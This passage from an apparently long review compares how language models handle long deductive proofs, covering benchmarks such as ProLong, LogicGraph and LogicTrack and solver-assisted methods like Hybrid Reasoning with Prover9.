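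With 144 variables, the largest size in this comparison, the worst error rate was about 1% for both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking, and more than 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking. The two DeepSeek results are strong evidence that reasoning at length helps, because they come from two modes of the same model.

R1's highest error rate was about 3.4%, and this was the same May 2025 version that failed on DeepRD. The contrast must therefore come mostly from several differences between the tasks.

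Equality works in both directions, so a model can group equal variables and merge two groups whenever it reads that a variable in one equals a variable in the other. It never has to decide which path to follow. One connecting path is also enough for a "yes", whereas a ProLong proof fails if any one of hundreds of conditions is missing.

The problems are smaller, too. Reasoning models made most of their mistakes close to the density where paths between variables are longest, near one connection per variable. There are 10,296 possible pairs of 144 variables, so at a probability of 1/144 the list contains only about 72 equalities. At that density, most random pairs have no connection, so a model that habitually answered "no" would usually be right. In denser lists most pairs are equal, but the paths are short.

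R1's error rate increased with the number of steps, from about 0.04% at three steps to 0.78% at seven, the greatest depth for which Zheng and colleagues quote a figure. The rate roughly doubled with each extra step. If that continued, it would reach about 30% at 12 steps. Extrapolating from such small numbers is unreliable, but near-perfect results up to seven steps are compatible with a collapse not far beyond them. With 200 variables, R1's error rate already exceeded 10% at some densities.

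*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also found that a chain of thought greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in one response. Its task was to retrieve and combine values, which required no search for a proof. Reasoning models seem able to carry out long computations when the record-keeping is simple, but they do much worse when they have to search among similar branches or find every one of many conditions.

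### Token limits, newer models and tools

The ProLong models could write at most 64,000 tokens, or 82,000 for the Qwen models. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget might have improved the results. It would probably have helped the Qwen3.5 models, which sometimes ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10.

The stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stopped long before they reached the token limit, averaging fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth. At depth 20, that is about 11 tokens per rule in the proof, hardly enough to write it out. The researchers set the reasoning effort to high where they could and told the models to think step by step, but they did not ask for a complete derivation. Some of the failures might therefore reflect a trained habit of keeping reasoning short, and a more demanding prompt might reduce them.

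More effort doesn't necessarily help. Tran and Saparov varied it for three models on the citation task. High effort raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 38% to 48%, but the other two models did not reliably improve.

Newer models may also do better. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 100% on a test of retrieving information from inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, which are far longer than ProLong's largest programs. If poor look-ups cause most of the failures, such a model might handle much longer proofs.

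But a model can retrieve well and still search poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on the same retrieval test, yet it answered "no" to nearly every citation question that needed a long path. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI reports the best score at any level of effort, while the model answered the citation questions at low effort. OpenAI's announcement includes no test of deduction depth, so Astra's performance on a problem like ProLong is unknown.

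The most practical objection is that the models had no tools. SWI-Prolog, a free program that runs Prolog code, solves even the largest ProLong problems in about half a second. Anyone who already has a rule base in Prolog is better off running it than asking a language model to work through it, and a model that can run code could run it too. DeepRD's English is almost as easy to handle, since its rules follow eight sentence patterns that a short program could translate.

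The results therefore matter most when the premises are in ordinary prose and are hard to translate, or when a model has to reason without tools. *Hybrid Reasoning*, which uses a solver to check a language model's steps, reports results on problems of 14 to 17 steps.

### Would separate modules do better?

Nobody ran Selection-Inference, LAMBADA, LogicTree or any similar system on these problems, so the failures show that reasoning models have a limit, but not that modular systems could go beyond it.

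Modular reasoners might handle longer proofs better. Separate model calls can keep each context short, and Zheng and colleagues found that R1 made fewer mistakes when it answered one question per context instead of ten. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that removing earlier history from the context made models without reasoning training less prone to repeat or build on their own mistakes. A fixed program also won't stop searching just because "unprovable" is an acceptable answer.

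However, Creswell and Shanahan's modules already had serious trouble at depth five. LogicTree stopped after 80 calls, whereas a ProLong proof of depth 20 would need at least 1,820 if each call applied one rule. Any call that searched the whole list of facts could also overlook one, as R1 did.

The controlling program could avoid these mistakes by looking up the rules and facts itself. But in ProLong, names always match exactly and there is never more than one rule to choose from, so the language model would have almost nothing left to do, and the system would in effect be a slow Prolog interpreter. Equally long proofs in varied English would test modules more fairly, because a program couldn't find the right premise by matching names.

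## LogicGraph: grading the proof instead of the answer

ProLong audited the explanations after the fact, whereas *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark around the proofs. Each problem gives a model some premises and a conclusion that follows from them, and the model has to find every distinct proof. Because there is no true-or-false question, a model can score only by writing valid steps.

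### Problems with several proofs

Suppose the rule base about Ada gains one fact and one rule:

- Fact 3: Ada is old.
- Rule 4: Old things are heavy.

"Ada is heavy" now has two proofs, the original one through "smooth" and a new one that takes a single step. To count proofs, Wu and colleagues look at the premises each one needs. A set of premises *S* is a minimal support for a goal *G* if *G* follows from *S* but not from any smaller set inside *S*:

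*S* ⊢ *G*, and *S′* ⊬ *G* for every *S′* ⊊ *S*

The set {Fact 1, Fact 2, Rule 1, Rule 2} is a minimal support, because removing any of the four breaks the proof. So is {Fact 3, Rule 4}. Adding Fact 2 to the second set would leave a valid proof with an unnecessary premise, so the larger set isn't minimal. Rewording a proof or reordering its steps doesn't produce a new one.

The generator works backwards from the conclusion. It picks one of seven standard argument forms and creates the premises it requires. To reach "Ada is heavy", for example, it might create "Ada is old" and "if Ada is old, she is heavy". It then treats some of the new premises as conclusions and repeats the process. To add another proof, it builds a second derivation for a conclusion it has already used. Each new premise gets a fresh symbol, which should prevent premises from combining into an unplanned proof. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp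 then turns the symbols into an English story, and the symbolic solver Prover9 checks that every planned step is valid and that the premises don't contradict each other.

The benchmark has 900 problems with 2 to 19 proofs each and an average depth of about six steps. One problem has 17 rules and three facts, and the goal is to prove that a research team completes its study of drought-resistant wheat. The shortest of the four proofs uses the premise that the team does its fieldwork in either spring or summer. If the team does it in spring and has advanced sensors, it completes the study. If the team does it in summer, it also completes the study. The team has the sensors, so it completes the study either way. The longest proof takes five steps and shares no premises with the shortest, so all of its premises are distractions when writing the shortest one.

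Prover9's checks do not show that the list of planned proofs is complete. This matters for the score that counts how many of those proofs a model finds, but not for the two main scores, which don't use the list.

### Checking each step against its citations

Models have to name the facts, rules and earlier steps that each step uses. Suppose a model writes that Ada is heavy and cites only Fact 2 (Ada is cold) and Rule 2 (things that are both smooth and cold are heavy). The grader handles it like this:

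1. A language model splits the response into separate proofs and replaces vague references, such as "from the previous step", with specific ones.
2. The language model translates the step into Prover9's notation, with the two cited premises as assumptions and "Ada is heavy" as the goal.
3. Prover9 tries to derive the goal from those assumptions alone. It fails, because neither of them makes Ada smooth.
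4. Prover9 also checks whether the final conclusion follows from only the given premises that the whole proof used.

The grader therefore rejects the step, which PrOntoQA's most lenient measure would have accepted.

To test the grader, four of the co-authors judged a set of proofs by hand. The grader's verdicts matched theirs on 98.8% of the steps and 95.2% of the whole proofs. Language models that judged the proofs directly did worse, even though they had reference proofs and the grader did not. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp matched the human verdicts on 71.5% of the proofs, while its thinking version and Gemini 3 Pro each matched them on about 84%.

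The model judges made mistakes in both directions. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the judge rejected a valid step because it combined several inferences. In another, the judges accepted a step that left out a necessary rule, apparently because they filled in the rule themselves. The second kind of mistake is worse for anyone who wants to rely on a proof, because it leaves a gap in the proof undetected.

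The human graders were not independent of the project. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote the English for the problems, translated the steps for the grader and was also one of the models tested. The grader might therefore handle its phrasing better than that of other models. This effect is probably small, because the grader agreed with the humans on 94.9% of the proofs when Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the steps instead. But DeepSeek may still have had an advantage because the problems were in its own wording.

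### Success rate and precision

The success rate is the share of problems for which a model writes at least one valid proof. Precision is the share of the proofs it offers that are valid. The results, in per cent, include three models that Wu and colleagues tested both with and without thinking:

| Model | Success rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 21.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.6 | 13.9 |
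| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91.2 | 76.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 36.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 61.7 | 47.8 |
| o3 | 58.3 | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 61.0 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking | 88.0 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.1 | 90.1 |

Precision is lower partly because the prompt asks for "all distinct and valid proof paths". A model asked for every proof, rather than just one, may continue after it has run out of good ones. On the wheat problem, Qwen3-235B without thinking offered six proofs, two of which were valid. That counts as a success, but the precision is only a third. One of the invalid proofs says that the team does its fieldwork in spring or summer, then cites the rule about summer and concludes that the team completes the study, without dealing with the spring case.

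Wu and colleagues found that when models can't find a valid route to the goal, they often make up an intermediate conclusion to reach it. Yang and colleagues had described the same behavior in 2022 in models that were given the goal. The precision scores therefore probably exaggerate how often a model would be wrong when asked for a single proof.

o3's low score, however, comes mostly from problems where all its proofs failed, because its precision on those is zero. Surplus proofs explain only a small part. If the overall figure is an average over problems, as the paper's worked example suggests, o3's precision on the problems where it found at least one valid proof was about 87% (50.8 / 58.3). The same calculation gives about 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, so bad extra proofs hurt that model more.

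Repeating a valid proof doesn't lower precision, so o3 scored 100% on the wheat problem even though it presented the same proof several times. Across the benchmark, it found on average only 17.9% of the planned proofs, compared with 59.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Missing the other proofs may not matter to someone who needs just one good one.

Wu and colleagues tested three models both with and without thinking. Thinking raised the success rate by about 9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 27 for DeepSeek and 62 for Qwen3-235B. The label "reasoning model" predicts much less when comparing different models. DeepSeek without thinking did slightly better than o3, and o3 was almost 38 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. So in 2025, only some reasoning models could write valid proofs.

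GPT-5.1, which Wu and colleagues list among the ordinary models, had a success rate of 21.6%, which seems too low to reflect only its logical ability. The grader fails a step that omits a necessary citation, even if the missing rule is in the problem and any reader could supply it. Steps with insufficient premises were among the most common errors across the models. A model that writes tersely could therefore fail on many proofs that a human reader would find incomplete but easy to repair.

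### How often right answers have flawed steps

Every conclusion in LogicGraph follows from its premises, so a model that always answered "yes, it follows" would be right every time. The benchmark therefore can't show how often a model reaches a right answer through bad reasoning on ordinary questions. Three other studies looked at this, each with a different kind of grader.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) used human graders. Its test set has 437 responses from ten models, with 2,044 steps in total. Two of the four source datasets ask questions about Wikipedia passages, and the other two use logic questions from exams such as the LSAT. Annotators marked a step as "faithful" if the passage stated it or it followed from the passage, which is close to step validity. Of the responses with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer, as did 47.3% of such responses to the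 logic questions.

This percentage is the share of flawed responses that reach the right answer. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning also depends on how common flawed responses are, so it need not be half. Suppose 40 of 100 responses contain a bad step and 20 of those are right, while 55 of the other 60 are right. Then 20 of the 75 right answers, or about 27%, have flawed reasoning.

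Pham and colleagues also chose the test responses because three model judges disagreed about them. This makes the test difficult for new judges but leaves out many clear cases, so the percentages don't describe a typical set of responses. The models were also mostly small. In this test set, 58.1% of GPT-4o-mini's steps were unfaithful, compared with an average of 23.8% for three open-weight models with 27 to 35 billion parameters.

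In a small experiment in the same paper, training that rewarded only the answer raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the logic questions from 50.7% to 53.5%, and more than doubled its score on the Wikipedia questions. But the share of its steps that a Qwen judge rated faithful fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. Adding a reward for faithful steps raised that share to 74.6% and improved accuracy further. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with smaller changes, while answer-only training barely changed the faithfulness of the 4-billion-parameter model. The Qwen judge had also helped label the data behind the extra reward, so the improvement may partly reflect the model learning to produce steps that this judge rates highly.

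Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, used a theorem prover. They collected 10,830 responses from five ordinary models and five reasoning models to problems from PrOntoQA-OOD, ProofWriter and FOLIO. GPT-4o translated the premises and the written steps into logic, and Vampire, a solver similar to Prover9, checked them. The researchers sorted right answers into four classes:

- T1: every step is correct, and together the steps prove the answer.
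- T2: some steps are wrong, but the correct ones still prove the answer.
- T3: every step is correct, but the steps don't prove the answer.
- T4: some steps are wrong, and the rest don't prove the answer.

In one T3 response, GPT-3.5 had to decide whether Fiona is not big. It proved instead that Anne is big, but happened to give the right label.

More than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's responses on PrOntoQA-OOD were in T1. Ordinary models often had similar answer accuracy on that dataset but less coherent reasoning. On ProofWriter, even reasoning models sometimes gave right answers without a valid proof. The translation failed in only about 1% of cases on these two datasets, but it failed on 31.9% of the FOLIO responses, which use more natural language.

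The test is more lenient than it sounds, because Zheng and colleagues count a step as correct if its statement follows from the problem's premises as a whole, whatever reason the model gave. "Ada is cold, so she is heavy" would pass, because the original rule base implies both statements. The proof check may not catch this error either. It tests whether the correct statements together imply the answer, and as the paper describes the procedure, those statements can include the answer itself. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that T1 includes responses with skipped steps. R1's 96% is therefore good evidence that it wrote few false statements, but weaker evidence that each step followed from the one before.

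Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, tested each step against the premises the model listed for it and any background assumptions the model stated. GPT-4o-mini translated the steps, and Z3 checked them. The system is mainly meant to make a model redo steps that fail, but the paper also reports how seven mostly small models did on eight benchmarks without this help. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, answered every ProofWriter question correctly, yet on average 24.6% of its steps did not pass. Across all eight benchmarks, it gave the right answer 68.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of its responses had both a right answer and every step verified.

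A valid step may still go unverified if it was translated badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 99% of the PrOntoQA answers right with 64.3% of its steps unverified, while Llama 3.1 8B got 85% right with 34.2% unverified. On problems this simple, the gap more likely comes from GPT-4o-mini having trouble translating Gemini's style of writing than from Gemini's logic being so much worse. Qwen2.5-7B had 100% unverified steps on a set of science questions because it gave its answers without writing any steps. The results from Hu and colleagues are best read as a rough upper limit on the share of invalid steps.

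### How large the gap is

These studies don't support a single figure for how much answer accuracy overstates proof quality. By the strictest count, only 38% of GPT-5-nano's right answers in LogicTrack had fully verified reasoning (26.1 / 68.5). By the lenient count in *Beyond Correctness*, nearly all of R1's responses on PrOntoQA-OOD were sound. The models and problems differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the grading criteria. The lenient test is enough for a reader who only wants to know that a response contains no false statements. If each step has to justify the next, as in a legal or medical argument that someone else must check, the stricter test is more relevant, and high answer accuracy is poor evidence of passing it. None of the graders tests causal faithfulness.

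The gap narrowed quickly among frontier models during 2025. The share of invalid proofs on LogicGraph fell from 26.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, which was released later that year. Some of that 9.9% may be valid proofs that were misgraded, since the grader disagreed with human annotators on about 5% of proofs. Stronger models have come out since, and the best of them may now write valid proofs almost every time on problems of around six steps.

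That would not settle the question for larger problems. GPT-5.5, which is newer than any model in the LogicGraph test, still often failed to give the correct reason for its right answers on ProLong's largest programs.

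## Hybrid Reasoning: a solver that checks a language model's steps

The LogicGraph grader runs Prover9 on a model's finished proofs, but a solver can also help find the answer. In 2023, Logic-LM and LINC already used a language model to translate problems and a solver to reason about them, as in the Z3 experiments on PrOntoQA. Logic-LM chose among several solvers and could show the model their error messages to help it correct its formulas. LINC had the model translate each problem several times, ran a theorem prover on each translation and took the majority answer.

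### How one bad clause spoils a translation

Both systems translate the whole problem before the solver starts. In first-order logic, where ∀x means "for every x", a correct translation of the Ada rule base looks like this:

- Quiet(ada)
- Cold(ada)
- ∀x (Quiet(x) → Smooth(x))
- ∀x ((Smooth(x) ∧ Cold(x)) → Heavy(x))
- ∀x (Red(x) → Light(x))

A solver can prove Heavy(ada) from these formulas almost instantly, but a small mistake in them can prevent it. If the model leaves out a bracket in the last formula, the solver can't read the file, even though the proof doesn't need that rule. If the model writes "Calm" instead of "Quiet" in the third formula, the solver reads everything but can no longer show that Ada is smooth, so it finds no proof and the system answers "unknown". The second kind of mistake is harder to catch because it produces no error message.

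Accuracy also depends on the formal language. In *Intermediate Languages Matter*, Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025) had seven language models translate the same ProofWriter and PrOntoQA problems into four formal languages. Average accuracy was 65.3% with first-order logic but 45.8% with Pyke, a language for if-then rules. The models often left out the line breaks that Pyke needs. In answer set programming, another rule language, they confused its two kinds of "not". Typical mistakes in first-order logic were misplaced brackets and predicates that took one argument in one formula and two in another.

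### Checking one step at a time

Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, describe a system called Hybrid Reasoning, which gives the solver much smaller pieces to check. Given the question "Is Ada heavy?", it might work like this:

1. The model writes a list of steps in English, each naming the premises and earlier steps it uses, and then a verdict of "true", "false" or "uncertain". Suppose it correctly derives that Ada is smooth from Fact 1 and Rule 1, but then stops and answers "uncertain".
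2. The model translates this one step into formulas, with Fact 1 and Rule 1 as premises and "Ada is smooth" as the conclusion. Prover9 proves the conclusion, so the system keeps the step. It would have dropped a step that Prover9 couldn't prove.
3. Because the verdict is "uncertain", a repair stage begins. The model translates all the original premises together with the step that passed, and Prover9 tries to prove that Ada is heavy. It succeeds, so the system changes the answer to "true". If it had failed, it would have tried to prove that Ada is not heavy.

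More formally, let *P* be the premises and *h* the statement in question, and let each step *dᵢ* cite a set of supports *Sᵢ*. The validated steps are

*D⁺* = {*dᵢ* : *Sᵢ* ⊢ *dᵢ*}

and the repair stage asks whether *P* ∪ *D⁺* ⊢ *h* and, if not, whether *P* ∪ *D⁺* ⊢ ¬*h*. For "Is Ada red?", Prover9 can prove neither, so the answer stays "uncertain".

If the model's verdict is "true" or "false", the system returns it unchanged, regardless of whether the steps pass Prover9's check. For example, if a model wrote "Ada is cold, so she is heavy" and answered "true", the system would drop that step but still return "true".

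Validated steps can help the repair stage when the translation of the whole problem is faulty. If "Calm" again replaces "Quiet" in Rule 1, Prover9 can still reach "heavy" because "Ada is smooth" is already on the list. Adding a consequence of the premises to the premises makes nothing new provable, but it might shorten a search that would otherwise run out of time.

### Accuracy on four datasets

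Canoğlu and Qara tested the system with five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They used 182 problems from FOLIO, 210 from the hard part of ProverQA, 225 from ProofWriter and 200 from PrOntoQA. The accuracies, averaged over the five models, were as follows in per cent:

| Method | FOLIO | ProverQA | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
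| Chain of thought | 80.9 | 65.0 | 87.0 | 99.5 |
| Logic-LM | 83.1 | 73.9 | 81.6 | 97.8 |
| LINC | 78.0 | 64.8 | 96.4 | 100 |
| Whole-problem translation | 77.5 | 71.5 | 97.2 | 100 |
| Hybrid Reasoning, first verdict | 82.3 | 65.0 | 87.4 | 99.9 |
| Hybrid Reasoning, after repair | 88.4 | 78.8 | 96.8 | 100 |

"Whole-problem translation" uses the same translation method and the same solver as Hybrid Reasoning, but applies them once to the entire problem.

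Hybrid Reasoning clearly leads on FOLIO, which has more natural English, and on ProverQA, which has longer proofs. Logic-LM came closest on both, trailing by 5.3 points on FOLIO (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 8.5) and 4.9 on ProverQA (2.4 to 7.3). The evidence for any single model is weaker. Hybrid Reasoning beat Logic-LM in all ten comparisons on these two datasets, but only one difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

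On ProofWriter, whole-problem translation did just as well, since the 0.4-point difference is well within the noise. ProofWriter's sentences are short and regular, so a model can translate them all at once. Logic-LM probably scored low on the same problems largely because it translates them into Pyke. Its score is therefore weak evidence about whole-problem translation in general, which reached 97.2% with first-order logic.

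### Valid steps that stop too soon

With a structured proof, the model's first verdict was hardly more accurate than with an ordinary chain of thought. Nearly all of the improvement came in the repair stage.

There was a lot to repair because the models often stopped reasoning too early. On ProverQA questions with a provable "true" or "false" answer, they answered "uncertain" 47.4% of the time and chose the opposite answer only 1.4% of the time. Across the three datasets with "uncertain" as a label, they wrote an average of 4.4 steps per question, and Prover9 validated 93% of those steps. But the ProverQA proofs that ended in a wrong "uncertain" averaged only 4.9 steps, compared with 8.7 for proofs that ended in a correct "true" or "false".

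In one ProofWriter problem, Grok 4.3 had to determine whether Bob is green. It derived that Bob is smart, then stopped and wrote that nothing connected Bob to being green or not green. But under the problem's rules, smart people are furry, furry red people are big, big people are kind, and people who are both kind and big are not green. Bob is red, so four more steps would have proved that he is not green, and Prover9 found that proof during repair.

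The ProLong models similarly drifted towards "unprovable" as the programs grew. In *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) also saw Claude Haiku stall on six small logic puzzles. Telling it which unknown to work on next helped more than pointing out contradictions.

The repair stage changed 378 answers. Of these, 326 went from wrong to correct, 19 went from correct to wrong, and 33 were wrong both before and after. The new answer was correct for 98.2% of the changes on ProofWriter, 90.5% on FOLIO and 78.4% on ProverQA.

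Repair also left 43.1% of the wrong "uncertain" verdicts on ProverQA unchanged. One of these problems asks whether Forest can survive in harsh environments. The proof needs the rule that any stealthy or agile snake is adaptable, but no premise states that Forest is a snake, though a human reader would gather this from the rest of the text. When the same model translated the whole problem literally, the rule could not apply to Forest, so the proof failed.

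### Formulas that contradict each other

Of the 52 changes that gave a wrong answer, 41 came from translations in which the formulas contradicted each other. Prover9 proves a statement by assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction, so if the premises already contain one, it can "prove" any statement. If the formulas implied both that Ada is heavy and that she is not, Prover9 could prove that she is red. The system tries to prove the statement before its negation, so all 41 answers became "true".

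A common cause was the phrase "either … or". One ProverQA problem includes the rule that everyone who either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults can express themselves. Other premises imply that Michelle thinks outside the box, and one says that she can't express herself. In ProverQA, "either … or" means exactly one of the two. On that reading, the premises are consistent and imply that Michelle also brings joy to adults, so the rule doesn't apply to her. GPT-5 Nano translated the phrase as "one or both". The rule then implied that Michelle can express herself, which contradicted the premise that she can't. From these contradictory premises, Prover9 proved that Michelle is creative, although the correct answer was "false".

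Another 28 changes rested on contradictory formulas but were correct because the right answer happened to be "true". Canoğlu and Qara calculate that if the system refused to change an answer when the formulas were contradictory, the share of correct changes on ProverQA would rise from 78.4% to 96.4%. Overall accuracy on that dataset would fall by 1.5 points to about 77.3%, which is still higher than every other method in the table. The drop is acceptable for anyone who wants reliable proofs, since the system would lose only answers it got right by luck, without a real proof.

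### How much the step checks contribute

Canoğlu and Qara also varied what the repair stage had to work with, using the same first verdicts each time. The average accuracies in per cent were:

| Premises available in repair | FOLIO | ProverQA | ProofWriter | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 82.3 | 65.0 | 87.4 | 83.6 |
| Original premises only | 86.9 | 77.0 | 97.4 | 90.3 |
| Original premises and all proposed steps | 85.2 | 77.0 | 93.1 | 88.8 |
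| Original premises and validated steps | 88.4 | 78.8 | 96.8 | 91.0 |

Repair raised accuracy by 7.4 points, of which 6.7 came from giving the solver the original premises and only 0.7 from adding the validated steps. Checking each step separately is the most distinctive part of the design, but most of the benefit comes from a much simpler rule, which accepts the model's answer when it gives a definite one and runs the solver when it doesn't. This works because the models often stop too early but rarely give a definite answer that is wrong. The solver searches more thoroughly, though its results depend on the translation.

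The checks still matter if a system reuses the model's steps. When the repair stage received every proposed step, it turned 89 correct "uncertain" answers into wrong ones, compared with 19 when it received only the validated steps. Most of these errors came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose steps failed the check most often.

In another test, Canoğlu and Qara let the solver override the "true" and "false" verdicts as well. It changed only 13 of 2,500, making seven correct answers wrong and fixing three wrong ones, so there was little reason to let it overrule the model. But it also proved the model's answer in 2,412 cases (about 96%). The standard version of the system offers no proof for these verdicts, but with some extra computation it could apparently provide one for most of them, as long as it first checked the formulas for contradictions.

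### Validated steps as a warning signal

The share of steps that pass the check can indicate how far to trust the model's verdict, without an answer key. On ProofWriter, the first verdict was right 91.3% of the time when every step passed, compared with 65.5% when only some did. The figures were 87.4% and 78.5% on FOLIO, and 65.3% and 57.1% on ProverQA. The signal is weak on ProverQA because a proof can stop before it reaches the goal even when every step is valid.

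A missing connection between the proof and the verdict may be a better warning. The model must state which step settles the question, and Prover9 checks that connection too. Of the 83 wrong verdicts of "true" or "false", 58 had no validated connection. In one, the premises say that Beijing is in northern China and the question is whether it is in southern China. The model answered "false", but the expected answer was "uncertain", because no premise says that a city can't be in both. This is the same gap as in "Is Ada light?". Canoğlu and Qara do not report how many correct verdicts also lacked a validated connection, so it is unclear how often this warning would be a false alarm.

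A failed check doesn't prove that a step is invalid. Prover9 rejected 2.8% of the steps that applied a single rule but 21.5% of those that combined several inferences. In about a quarter of the rejected combined steps, the model's explanation included a premise that was missing from its citations. Those steps may have been valid with that premise added.

A step can also pass without being established, because Prover9 checks it only against the supports it cites. Suppose a model claims without any basis that Ada is red, then uses Rule 3 to conclude that she is light. Prover9 rejects the first step but accepts the second, since "light" follows from "red" under Rule 3. The repair stage would then receive "Ada is light" as a premise. On FOLIO, 12.8% of the accepted steps cited a rejected one. This did little harm, as 25 of the 30 changed answers that had such steps among their premises were correct.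 The system could avoid the problem by accepting a step only if all the earlier steps it cites have passed.

Even a fully validated proof may not explain the model's answer, and Canoğlu and Qara say they don't assume it does. When the repair stage changes an answer, the new one comes from the solver's proof, which need not use any of the model's steps. In the problem about Bob, Prover9 could have reached the answer from the translated premises alone, without the model's one written step.

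### Were these reasoning models?

The chain-of-thought baseline asked for only "a short reasoning" before the answer, which makes it sound like a test of ordinary models. But Canoğlu and Qara kept each model's thinking setting the same for every method. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5 Nano ran at high reasoning effort, Qwen 3.5 Flash had thinking switched on, Grok 4.3 ran at low effort, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used its default. The models could therefore reason before they wrote the short explanation, or even when the prompt asked for only a label. The ProverQA results for each model, in per cent, were:

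| Model | Thinking setting | Label only | Chain of thought | Hybrid Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | High | 71.0 | 71.4 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | High | 59.0 | 59.0 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Default | 49.0 | 59.0 | 78.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | Low | 71.9 | 63.8 | 81.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | On | 76.2 | 71.9 | 78.6 |

Reasoning models can therefore benefit from a solver, even at high effort, but the benefit varied widely. It was largest for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 Nano, which did worst without help. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored only 2.4 points higher with the solver than when it gave just a label, a difference of five problems out of 210.

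The five models are mostly small or cheap, and the study includes none of the strongest ones. All five scored between 76.2% and 81.0% with a solver, so translation may limit the scores more than the models' reasoning does. A solver would have far fewer errors to correct in a model that already solved 90% of these problems alone.

The extra accuracy also takes more computation. Each step needs its own translation, so a proof of four or five steps takes at least five model calls, and an "uncertain" verdict adds more. Canoğlu and Qara list this as a limitation but don't report token counts, so a stronger model, or several attempts by the same one, might have worked as well with the same computation.

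### Solvers with stronger models

Beiser and colleagues included DeepSeek-R1 in their comparison of formal languages, and whether it scored higher with a chain of thought or with a solver depended on the token limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, R1's best score was 81.8% with a chain of thought and 74.0% with a solver. With a limit of 20,480 tokens, those scores rose to 99.0% and 99.8%.

R1 reasons at length before it gives an answer or writes any formulas, so the lower limit often cut it off. A solver can do little with an incomplete set of formulas. The limit also changed which language worked best. At 2,048 tokens, translation into answer set programming averaged 48.2%, compared with 21.1% for first-order logic, probably because answer set programs are shorter.

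The solver's narrow win at the higher limit is weak evidence, because its 99.8% is the best of 16 results, from eight prompt styles on two datasets, while the 99.0% it beat is the better of only two. With a typical prompt, the solver did worse, and its averages for the four languages ranged from 77.3% to 88.8%. Smaller models gained much more from the solver. The best score for Ministral 8B rose from 86.6% with a chain of thought to 100% with a solver, and for Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 68.8% to 93.2%.

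The strongest models in a later study gained even less from a solver. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model. Each model had one attempt at solving each problem itself and one at translating it for a solver. On ProofWriter, the solver raised accuracy by between 0.06 and 2.23 points. On PrOntoQA, every model scored 100% with or without the solver, and on a set of ordering puzzles, all four did slightly worse with it. The average change was less than one point for every model.

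In 2023, Logic-LM raised GPT-4's accuracy on ProofWriter by 11.55 points. It used error messages to correct its formulas, among other aids that Wang and colleagues deliberately left out, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. But they differ mainly because the newer models already scored between 96.4% and 98.6% on ProofWriter without a solver, which left almost no room for improvement.

Translating a problem is easier for a model than solving it, as the experiments with Z3 on PrOntoQA also suggested. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters nearly matched GPT-5 as translators. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters almost never produced usable formulas because they kept trying to solve the problem themselves. Wang and colleagues suspect that R1's training put too little weight on following instructions.

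### Solvers on longer proofs

Wang and colleagues also used ProverQA's method to generate new problems with up to 17 steps. They measured how well each approach kept its accuracy:

retention = accuracy at 14–17 steps / accuracy at 1–2 steps

Retention, the ratio of accuracy on the longest problems to accuracy on short ones, was 76.7% with a solver and 62.2% with a chain of thought. Both approaches scored above 90% on short problems, so accuracy on the longest ones must have been roughly 69% to 77% with the solver and 56% to 62% with the chain of thought. The two were almost equal on problems of up to five steps. The solver's lead was about five points at six to nine steps, eight points at 10 to 13 and 14 points at 14 to 17.

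Most of the chain-of-thought failures on deep problems came from wrong inferences or misread premises, not from made-up facts. The solver doesn't make such mistakes, but its accuracy also fell because longer problems contain more sentences to translate. Translation errors accumulate by the same formula, with sentences in place of steps. If a model translates each sentence correctly 99% of the time and the proof depends on 30 of them, all 30 will be right only about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). Checking small pieces separately, as Hybrid Reasoning does, might reduce these errors, but Canoğlu and Qara tested no problems with more than nine steps.

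The way Wang and colleagues selected their problems probably makes chain of thought look better than it should. They discarded any problem for which a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's, to remove bad translations from logic into English. This would also have removed correctly translated problems that the model got wrong, and there were probably more of those at greater depths.

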